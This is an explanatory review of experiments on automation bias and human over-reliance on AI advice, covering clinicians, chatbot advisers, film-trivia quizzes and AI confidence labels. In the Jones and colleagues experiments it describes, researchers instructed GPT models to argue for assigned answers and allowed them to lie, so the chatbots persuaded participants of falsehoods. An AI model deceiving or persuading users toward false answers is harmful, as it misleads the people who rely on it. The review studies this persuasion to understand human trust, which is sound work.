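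The researchers also conclude that the errors induced automation bias, but the design doesn't fully support this because it compared wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. A physician who would miss a diagnosis alone but gets it right with good advice adds to the difference, even if bad advice would not have influenced the answer. The physicians didn't give a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so nobody can exclude such cases. The whole difference may still be the figure that matters to a hospital choosing between a more and a less accurate system, but it overstates, by an unknown amount, how often physicians abandon a right diagnosis.

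Another approach is to warn physicians about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating supplied by three other language models and a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues suggest that such signals could help preserve clinical judgment. But the traffic light showed physicians which recommendations were suspect, so they may have done better by following a second adviser rather than by getting better at finding mistakes themselves.

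### Whether experience protects

The most direct comparisons between novices and experts come from studies of radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which came with false alarms from an AI.

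| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right → wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but wrong suggestions still caused errors in over a third of the most experienced mammogram readers' ratings. The false alarms did not affect the most experienced brain scan readers on this measure. However, each brain scan row covers only 30 readings, and there were only nine readers in all, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could change a row considerably.

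*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports that even among trainees, those with more advanced training were much less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In the study, 20 radiology residents were given written breast-imaging cases with simulated AI advice, and the odds ratio for more advanced training was 0.09. At that ratio, if junior residents followed wrong advice half the time, senior ones would do so about 8% of the time. Some residents classified a case correctly but still changed the patient's management to match the wrong advice, an error that recording only the classification would have missed.

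The effect was weaker among the pathologists. Their reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands (under five years, five to ten, ten to 15, and over 15). The total drop from the lowest band to the highest was 0.18, about a third of the average weight. Only two of the 28 pathologists had under five years of experience, so the result for the lowest band is uncertain.

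But resisting more wrong advice doesn't by itself show that experienced pathologists have better judgment about when to rely on an AI. They may just rely on it less, and Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may also reject accurate predictions.

Confidence doesn't reliably protect against over-reliance either. Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less. But pathologists were more confident on average with the AI than without it, and the more confident they were while using it, the more they relied on it. Agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, or confidence in the AI may have led them to agree with it.

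In a later study by Mosier and others, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, so experience may make these errors more likely. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation, because someone who has flown with a reliable system for years has years of evidence that it doesn't need watching. A radiologist's experience, by contrast, consists largely of reading images, so it directly improves the skill needed to notice that the AI is wrong.

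### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers usually plant errors, and they plant far more than a good system would make. In the AI-literacy trial, half of the cases contained errors for one group, as did 30% of the later mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because of the high error rate and partly because the AI was simulated.

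The total harm in such an experiment is therefore higher than it would be in a clinic. If wrong advice lowers the score on a case by 28 points and half of the cases come with wrong advice, the average loss is 14 points per case. If only 5% do, the average loss is 1.4 points, and the benefit of correct advice in the other 95% could easily outweigh it.

When an AI is accurate, automation bias can cause few errors overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of knee scans in which an AI system raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or less than 2% of all diagnoses, to automation bias.

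However, each error may do more harm in practice. People who see frequent mistakes have a reason to keep checking, and participants in an experiment may suspect a trick. A physician may check less after months of right answers, and so may a programmer who has approved hundreds of a coding agent's actions. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. An AI tends to fail on unusual or ambiguous cases, where the physician is also less sure of the answer, but a researcher can plant an error in a case that most physicians would get right alone.

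Experiments with realistic error rates would avoid these problems, but they would have to be very large, because an accurate AI gives people few wrong answers to follow.

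## Advisers that are always right or always wrong

An AI system's frequent mistakes give people a reason to check its answers only if they can recognize the mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is over five conversations with it.

In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. The questions were so hard that people did no better than guessing (49% right in the first experiment). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

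The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. Jones and colleagues told the adviser which answer to argue for, and told the models they could lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. Participants knew only that the adviser might sometimes be wrong.

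### Two measures and one test conversation

Persuader success is the share of conversations after which the participant chooses the adviser's answer. Confidence change is how far the participant's confidence moves toward that answer, even if the participant doesn't switch. The researchers score confidence from −100 (certain of the other answer) to +100 (certain of the adviser's) and halve the difference between the scores before and after the conversation. Someone who goes from 60% confident in her own answer to 40% confident in the adviser's moves from −60 to +40, which counts as 50 points.

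The fifth conversation tests whether people learned from the first four. In those four, an adviser that is always right might persuade more people just because it is easier to argue well for a correct answer. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's first answer, and its earlier record did not determine whether it was right. A difference between groups should therefore come from what people learned in the earlier conversations.

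Some people would change their answer even if the adviser had no influence. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's initial confidence. It is 40% for someone who is 20% confident and 2.5% for someone who is 95% confident.

### The effect of feedback

The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the last question was one the participant had felt very unsure about. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or get a one-line hint. Its last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

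The table shows how often the chatbot succeeded in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure participants) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure participants) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (confident participants) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 (confident participants) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

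When people got feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, although Jones and colleagues had predicted some difference and registered that prediction before analysing any data.

People may still have learned a little without feedback. With about 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the good adviser's advantage without feedback runs from roughly −30 to +10 points. Even the top of that range is far below the 46-point advantage with feedback.

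In the last conversation of the third experiment, participants were right at first and the adviser was wrong, so the share who resisted its advice is the RSR from the dermatology experiment. With feedback, the RSR was 33% when the adviser had a good record and 79% when it had a bad one. Feedback on a good record therefore made people easier to mislead. This was not necessarily poor judgment, because they had just learned that the adviser was right four times out of four and that two of their own four confident answers were wrong.

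In the first experiment, 61% of people who had a bad adviser still adopted its answer after four confirmed errors, well above the chance rate of about 40%. Their behavior is harder to justify, because on a two-choice question an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right. You can simply choose the opposite answer. Many of these participants followed the adviser even though, as a group, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

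### Whether reliance starts high and falls

GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation of the fourth experiment, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary until the adviser had proved itself. The figure was 90% after four right answers, but the increase could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the share of people who disagreed with the adviser and were persuaded by it fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations if it was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. The researchers conclude that people trust language models highly at first and lose that trust when they see evidence of errors.

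An ideal learner who started with high expectations would show much the same pattern. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard formula for how such a learner's estimate of an AI's accuracy should change:

new estimate = (*S* × first estimate + successes) / (*S* + successes + failures).

*S* is how many observations the first estimate counts as. Suppose someone expects 80% accuracy and *S* is 10. Four successes raise the estimate to 12/14, or 86%, and four failures lower it to 8/14, or 57%. Failures change the estimate more here because they are more surprising and the estimate has little room to rise above 80%.

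Persuasion had more room to rise in the third experiment, because participants were confident in their own answers. Feedback on a good record raised persuasion from 38% to 67%, about as much as feedback on a bad record lowered it (from 48% to 21%). This suggests that an AI can gain influence through a good record, at least when people know about it. But part of the rise may have occurred because feedback also showed participants that they were often wrong when they felt sure.

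People don't always learn enough from feedback. Biswas and colleagues had 240 US adults do three tasks with a simulated AI that was right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time, depending on the task. After every answer, participants learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated its chance of being right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes. In the example above, four failures would lower the estimate from 80% to about 69% instead of 57%.

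That average combines two kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same 7,200 answers and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. Among those that did, the average response was about 95% of the ideal. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove that someone ignored the feedback, because people may round their answers or not bother to report a small change. But designers need to know whether users are missing the evidence or noticing it and responding too weakly. Users may also change their estimate without changing how much they rely on the AI.

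People can learn difficult patterns with enough practice. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly used an AI's reported confidence to predict whether its answer was right. They improved even when higher confidence meant the answer was less likely to be right.

### Static hints and human advisers

A conversation might build a rapport that makes people trust a helpful chatbot more. To test this, Jones and colleagues gave half of the participants in the third experiment a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint stated the adviser's answer without reasons. In the last trial, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints only 17%. But when participants got feedback, the adviser's record affected how persuasive both were. Hints persuaded 25% of people when the adviser had a good record and 6% when it had a bad one.

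Persuasion rates were 46 percentage points higher with a good record than with a bad one in conversations, and 19 points higher with hints. The effects are more similar when measured as odds. A good record multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 7.6 in conversations and 5.2 with hints, and the difference between these effects was not significant. A simple explanation is that people learn how well the adviser's answer predicts the right one, and that conversation separately makes the advice more persuasive. However, the record affected confidence change more in conversations than with hints, though this difference was only just significant, so rapport may still play some part.

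The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. It included 263 decision-makers from an online panel, all of whom received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants' final answers matched GPT-5's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. The next table covers only disagreements.

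| Adviser | First conversation | Fifth, always right before | Fifth, right half the time before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 50% | 51% | 45% |

The experiment mainly compares how well the two kinds of adviser argued, though Jones and colleagues describe the result as greater trust in AI than in people. Nobody told participants which kind they had, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. Their guess made no significant difference to how often the human persuaded them. The human advisers' typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for GPT-5. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in about 5%. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had found the questions as hard as everyone else, and a physics teacher might have done much better.

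The same weakness could explain why a good record helped GPT-5 but not the humans. Participants noticed that the always-right human advisers had made fewer errors, but did not rate them as significantly more reliable. Someone who gives the right answer with a muddled explanation may seem to have guessed. The one-line hints came without explanations, so they would not have had this problem.

### When arguing for the truth helped

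Listening carefully may not protect people from false claims, because language models can argue for those persuasively too. Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations in which the adviser's record did not determine whether it was right. In these conversations, language models persuaded 81% of people when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood.

This advantage grew with people's confidence in their first answer. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Most of the change came from people whose first answer was right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the chance that the AI model would talk them out of that answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong, the chance of persuasion fell only from 83% to 77%. People who were confident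 and right may have known a reason for their answer that they could check the argument against. With one-line hints, they had no argument to check, and the truth had no advantage.

Confidence is an unreliable defence, however, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The advantage may also shrink as models get better at arguing. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people of true answers and 33% of false ones, while GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance.

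People who resisted a chatbot's false answers did not trust it less afterward. In the third experiment's first four conversations without feedback, the chatbot persuaded participants who disagreed with it 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% of the time when it was false. Yet in the fifth conversation, the chatbot that had argued for four falsehoods was at least as persuasive as the one that had told the truth. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their answers but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

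Even those who learned that the adviser was often wrong couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, the always-wrong chatbot had been instructed to mislead participants, but those who used it rated this explanation (5.9 out of 7) about as likely as the chatbot having made mistakes (5.7).

### How far the results generalise

When people aren't told the right answers, they often judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, a clue that the experiments removed. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021), 301 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Three versions of an AI were each right on 70% of the first 20 cases, but they agreed with most people's confident predictions on 40%, 70% or 100% of those cases. On later cases, participants followed the 100% version more than the 40% version. *The role of decision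 confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) also reports that, without feedback, people's trust in advisers depended mainly on agreement, though changes in their confidence still partly reflected the advisers' accuracy.

Agreement helps people judge an adviser when they know the subject. Suppose a user's confident answers to yes-or-no questions are right 80% of the time. An always-right adviser will agree with her on 80% of those questions, and an always-wrong one on only 20%. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, both advisers agreed with participants half the time in the first four conversations, because the researchers chose two questions each participant had got right and two they had got wrong. An expert using a terrible chatbot in her field would probably notice its errors much sooner. A user who knows little about the subject is closer to the participants, and agreement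 may mislead her if the AI shares her misconceptions.

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university who received no pay for correct answers. The fourth experiment shows that other adults also learn from feedback, but it had no group without feedback, so the main negative result comes only from students. Participants had to choose one of two answers, so the experiments can't show whether advice makes people less willing to say "I don't know".

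The second experiment found no trend in reliance over its five short conversations, but these are too few to show whether reliance would rise or fall over months of use. Longer use gives people more chances to catch a contradiction or hear about an error from someone else, but it could also make them less careful.

The chatbots in these experiments were also told to defend a random answer, which an ordinary assistant doesn't usually do. An ordinary assistant may express doubt when it is unsure or back down when a user objects. GPT-4.5 backed down in only a few per cent of conversations, nearly always when defending a falsehood, and GPT-5 never did. An honest assistant might therefore reveal its mistakes more often. But it would also make far fewer mistakes than an adviser that is always wrong, so users would have less evidence to learn from.

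Rare errors make calibration difficult even with perfect feedback. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of giving four right answers in a row, and one that is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance. A user would need to check about 200 answers from each system to tell them apart reliably. The experiments show that people can learn to tell very good advisers from very bad ones, which is much easier.

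### Which tasks give quick feedback

Biswas and colleagues point out that users can often check AI-written code by running it, and can check grammar or cited facts soon after receiving an answer. Jones and colleagues contrast this with questions whose answers arrive late, depend on many causes or never arrive. Lu and Yin add cases in which the decision itself prevents users from learning the outcome. For example, a college that rejects an applicant on an AI's advice never finds out how she would have done there.

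| Task | When the user finds out | What the user may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Seconds or minutes | Faults that the tests don't cover, such as a security hole |
| Checking a cited fact | Minutes | A passage on the right topic that doesn't support the claim |
| Financial, dietary or career advice | Months or years | What would have happened with different advice |
| Job applications and business decisions | Weeks or longer | Whether the advice or something else caused the result |
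| College admissions | Years, and only for those admitted | Good applicants whom the college rejected |
| Historical, personal or political questions | Often never | Whether the advice was right at all |

When feedback is slow, an overall accuracy figure can partly replace it. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the AI had been on the first 20 cases. Participants' reliance then depended mainly on this figure, and no longer on how often the AI had agreed with them. An accuracy figure is useful only if someone has tested the AI on similar questions with known answers. Such tests hardly exist for business strategy. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests checking the assumptions and the quality of the evidence behind a strategic recommendation, because no one can yet observe whether it will succeed.

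Without such checks, people may judge an AI's advice on slow tasks by its performance on quick ones. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. The researchers call this irrational because the tasks were unrelated, though some carry-over seems sensible when the same system does both tasks and the user knows nothing else about it. But a programmer who has watched a chatbot fix hundreds of bugs may trust its pension advice more than she should, and she may not find out for decades whether that advice was good.

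## Quiz questions with an "I don't know" option

Jones and colleagues made people choose between two answers even when they didn't know which was right, but in ordinary life people can often decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

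Some participants could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model made by StepFun. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would invent answers. They wanted to rule out that people were sensibly relying on a good tool.

Participants typed their answers. The researchers counted blank responses, random typing and phrases such as "I don't know" as abstentions, and hesitant guesses such as "green?" as answers.

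### Results of the five experiments

The table shows the results for participants who had no money at stake. Accuracy is the share of all six questions they answered correctly, and confidence is their average rating from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | How the AI group got advice | Abstention, no AI → AI | Accuracy, no AI → AI | Confidence, no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 35.7% → 6.4% | Not reported | Not measured |
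| 1b | Recorded, on request | 43.6% → 2.6% | Not reported | Not measured |
| 2 | Recorded, on request | 17.3% → 1.4% | 27.6% → 10.0% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
| 3 | Recorded, on request | 31.7% → 1.7% | 27.8% → 10.5% | Not measured |
| 4 | Recorded, always displayed | 34.5% → 1.2% | 27.1% → 7.2% | Not measured |

In Experiment 1a, the live model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments reused three of its answers to each question from that experiment. For each question, they showed each participant one of the three at random.

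The best-known figures, from Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, come from several experiments. With AI advice, abstention fell from 44% to 3% in Experiment 1b, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% on average across Experiments 2 to 4, and confidence rose from 30% to 76% in Experiment 2. In Experiment 2, people without AI abstained on only 17% of questions, possibly because having to rate their confidence in an answer encouraged them to give one.

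### Requested and displayed advice

People often see AI advice they didn't ask for, such as the summaries at the top of search results. In Experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question. It reduced abstention by 33 percentage points, compared with 30 points in Experiment 3, where participants had to ask for it.

This comparison provides little evidence about whether having to request advice matters, because participants in Experiment 3 requested it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions (88%). The researchers also ran the two experiments separately rather than randomly assigning people to requested or displayed advice. Displaying advice might make more difference in a task where people seldom ask for it.

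### Rewards for accuracy and penalties for error

In Experiments 2 to 4, about half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. Under this rule, answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Each cell below shows the result without money at stake, then with it.

| Experiment | Abstention without AI | Abstention with AI | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
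|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.3% → 21.1% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 27.6% → 33.4% | 10.0% → 17.3% |
| 3 | 31.7% → 40.7% | 1.7% → 7.8% | 27.8% → 26.9% | 10.5% → 16.0% |
| 4 | 34.5% → 39.3% | 1.2% → 7.1% | 27.1% → 27.1% | 7.2% → 14.3% |

Money had no significant effect on abstention in Experiment 2, where participants read the payment rule only once. When the researchers repeated the rule with every question, abstention among people with AI rose by about six points. Participants who could choose whether to get advice also asked for it less often (4.53 requests instead of 5.27 in Experiment 3), and people with AI became more accurate in all three experiments.

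Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on abstention, but they found no significant evidence of this. In Experiment 3, money raised the abstention rate by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it. The proportional increase was much larger with AI: the rate more than quadrupled, while it rose by about a quarter without AI.

They still answered far more often than was in their interest. Under the payment rule, the average participant with AI in Experiment 3 would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for the average participant without it.

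Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from participants looking up the answers, which the researchers did not track. In Experiment 2, money also raised accuracy by six points among people without AI. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) notes that paying people for right answers generally doesn't help them remember more, so better memory is an unlikely explanation.

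### What a forced answer hides

Suppose a quiz participant has no idea what Monica drives. If they must answer, they guess a scooter, then switch to a Fiat 500 on the AI's advice. Both answers are wrong, so the advice seems to have done no harm. RAIR and RSR exclude this case because the participant's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong. If participants can answer "I don't know", this one does so without the AI but writes "Fiat 500" with it, and the researcher can see that the advice produced an error.

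Such errors were common. In Experiment 3, people with no money at stake gave 40.5 wrong answers per 100 questions without AI and 87.8 with it. Of these 47 extra wrong answers, 30 correspond to the drop in abstentions and 17 to the drop in right answers.

It is less clear why people stopped abstaining. In Koriat and Goldsmith's account, people judge how likely their best answer is to be right and give it if that likelihood passes a threshold, which depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Advice could therefore reduce abstention by lowering the threshold or by making people more confident.

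Marcoccia and colleagues favour the explanation that the threshold for answering fell, but the confidence ratings fit an unchanged threshold at least as well. If the threshold stays at 50%, someone who is 30% sure will abstain and someone who is 76% sure will answer.

*Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, 2014) describes a procedure that can separate the two. Participants answer every question, rate their confidence in each answer, and then decide which answers to submit. Their threshold is the confidence level above which they submit answers. If AI advice lowers this threshold, people will submit answers they would otherwise have considered too doubtful.

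Convenience may also have played a part. Participants earned a basic fee of 30 pence, and without AI they could finish fastest by leaving the boxes blank or typing nonsense, both of which counted as abstentions. Some of the people who "suspended judgment" may therefore never have thought about the question. With AI, copying the advice was nearly as quick.

### Calculating the four measures

A study that lets people decline to answer should report how often they decline, how often they are right when they answer, how many of all the questions they get right, and how their confidence compares with their accuracy. This table gives these measures for the participants in Experiment 2 who had no money at stake.

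| Measure | Calculation | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Abstentions / all questions | 17.3% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy over all questions | Right answers / all questions | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Accuracy among answers given | Right answers / (all questions − abstentions) | 27.6 / 82.7 = 33.4% | 10.0 / 98.6 = 10.1% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | Average confidence − accuracy over all questions | 29.6 − 27.6 = +2.0 | 75.9 − 10.0 = +65.9 |

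Accuracy over all questions and accuracy among answers given are identical when people must answer everything, but they can move in opposite directions when people can say "I don't know". Suppose a cautious person answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 18 right. With AI, she answers all 100 and gets 60 right. The first figure rises from 18% to 60%, while the second falls from 90% to 60%. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, her score rises from 16 to 20. If a wrong answer subtracts three points, which is probably closer to the harm errors do in medicine, her score falls from 12 to −60.

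Confidence minus accuracy measures how much people overestimate the accuracy of their own answers. It differs from the trust gap, which compares their trust in the system with the system's performance. The subtraction makes sense only if people use the scale as a percentage, so that 76 means a 76% chance of being right. The question was only "How confident are you about your answer?", so some people may not have meant their number that way.

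Participants also rated their confidence after abstaining, when they had no answer to rate. Someone who writes "I don't know" might choose 0 because she has no answer, or 100 because she is certain she doesn't know. Depending on what these people chose, the gap for answers given could be anywhere from about −18 to +2 points without AI. With AI, participants abstained so rarely that the gap must be between about +65 and +67 points. It would be better to collect confidence only for answers given, or to ask everyone for a best guess first.

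### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

If researchers select questions that an AI answers wrongly, anyone who follows its answers will lose accuracy. The fall from 27% to 9% is therefore not an estimate of how AI affects people's accuracy in general, and Marcoccia and colleagues say they were not trying to measure how accurate AI assistants are. They also tried the questions on stronger models, and by their answer key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash would each have got five of the six right.

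Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, avoided this problem by making the AI right or wrong at random. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Accuracy was 45.8% without AI, 71.0% when the AI was right, and 31.5% when it was wrong. At these rates, access to the AI would raise people's accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they behaved the same however reliable it was.

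The choice of questions also inflates the overconfidence. Shaw and Nave found average confidence of 65.3% without AI and 77.0% with it. Their AI was right about half the time, so accuracy with AI averaged about 51%. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points without AI and 26 with it, an increase of 6 points, compared with 64 in the film experiment. Confidence rose in both experiments, and that rise does not depend on the scoring.

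The fall in abstention also holds despite the objection. Participants couldn't easily tell that the advice was wrong, so correct advice would probably have reduced abstention at least as much. But then most of the people who stopped saying "I don't know" would have answered correctly instead. A fall in abstention therefore shows that advice influenced people, but it is evidence of over-reliance only when the advice is wrong.

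Even then, following the advice may have been reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants knew only that the answers came from an AI, and they got no feedback that could have shown them it was unreliable. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time should follow it when she has no idea herself, even with a penalty for errors. Her mistake is overestimating this chatbot, which makes her willing to answer.

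People with AI also gave fewer right answers than people without it, which selection alone doesn't explain. If they had used the advice only where they would otherwise have abstained or been wrong, their accuracy would have stayed at about 27%, but it fell by two-thirds. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out.

Some of those answers may have been lucky or vague, though. The answer key accepts "a car" for Monica's vehicle, and green, brown or blue for the turtle's color. Goldsmith and colleagues point out that people who are unsure often give a less precise answer, which is more likely to be right. Someone who would have written "a car" but wrote "Fiat 500" instead has replaced a vague correct answer with a specific wrong one, but she hasn't given up any knowledge of the film.

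The recorded advice was sometimes right. One of the 18 answers was that the turtle is green, which the key accepts. Another was that the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears white with dark blue trim, and the key accepts "white". A participant who copied every answer would therefore score between 6% and 11% on average, depending on whether the coders marked the uniform answer correct. People with AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, so most of their right answers may have come from the AI.

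People can overestimate their performance even when AI helps them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about three points better with AI but overestimated their scores by about four points. WBUR (2026), a Boston radio station, reports that participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

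None of this shows how often people would abstain if they used an AI that was usually right. To find out, researchers could randomize whether the AI's advice is right or wrong, as Shaw and Nave did, and let people answer "I don't know". They could count how many people switched from "I don't know" to a right answer and how many switched to a wrong one.

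## Showing users how confident the AI is

The people in the film quiz had no way of telling which of the chatbot's answers to doubt. Displaying how confident the AI is in each answer can help, but only if the AI is right more often when its confidence is high. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when the display misleads people. They had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the label matched the quality of the advice, but by only 2 points where it did not.

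### When a confidence score is calibrated

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of all the answers marked 80%, for example, 80% should be right. To test this, researchers group answers with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. The usual summary, expected calibration error, adds up these differences, ignoring their sign and weighting each group by its size:

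expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

A calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to accept, so researchers also measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for scores that separate the answers perfectly.

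Here are three invented systems that each get 15 of 20 questions right:

| Confidence scores | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on ten answers (6 right), 90% on ten (9 right) | 0 | 0.70 |
| 75% on all 20 answers (15 right) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% on ten answers (6 right), 100% on ten (9 right) | 0.15 | 0.70 |

If a system gives every answer a confidence score of 75%, users can tell how accurate it is overall but not which answers to check. The system with scores of 80% and 100% overstates its accuracy by 15 points on average, but a user who knew this could still use the scores to find the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

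### Puzzles with matching and misleading labels

Fregosi and colleagues gave everyone the same 20 puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw the advice and its label, and then kept or changed their choice. They also rated how useful the advice was, from 1 to 4. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%.

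The researchers called a confidence label calibrated if it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had labels that were the wrong way round, and five had labels of medium confidence.

"Calibrated" has a different meaning here than usual. An AI calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it marks 90%. In this experiment, the matching labels always correctly indicated whether the advice was right, and the misleading labels never did. The gap between 20 points and 2 is therefore probably larger than the gap between a well-calibrated AI and an ordinary overconfident one.

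| Measure | Matching label | Misleading label | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 | 0.53 | 5.96 |
| Usefulness (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.48 | 1.87 |

Automation bias is the odds ratio from the dominance view, and conservatism bias is the equivalent ratio for correct advice. A conservatism bias above 1 means that people who were wrong at first rejected the correct answer more often than they adopted it.

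All the differences in the table would appear if people simply followed confident advice more than hesitant advice. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the label didn't fit the advice, but this explanation is simpler. Automation bias concerns only wrong advice, and wrong advice with a matching label is the same as wrong advice with low confidence, so the two figures of 0.14 come from the same decisions. The same is true of the two figures of 0.46, and of the pairs of similar figures for conservatism bias.

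The usefulness ratings don't settle the question either. People rated advice with matching labels 0.12 points higher than advice with misleading ones, but they rated high-confidence advice 0.61 points higher than low-confidence advice. The first difference could arise even if people rated only the confidence label. For example, if four of the eight matching labels and two of the seven misleading ones were high, the difference would be 0.13 points. Fregosi and colleagues don't report how many were high in each group.

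The experiment shows that people take confidence labels largely at face value. Eight of the 15 high or low labels were a good guide and seven were a bad one, so the labels were almost useless overall. Participants followed them anyway, probably because they never learned which advice had been right.

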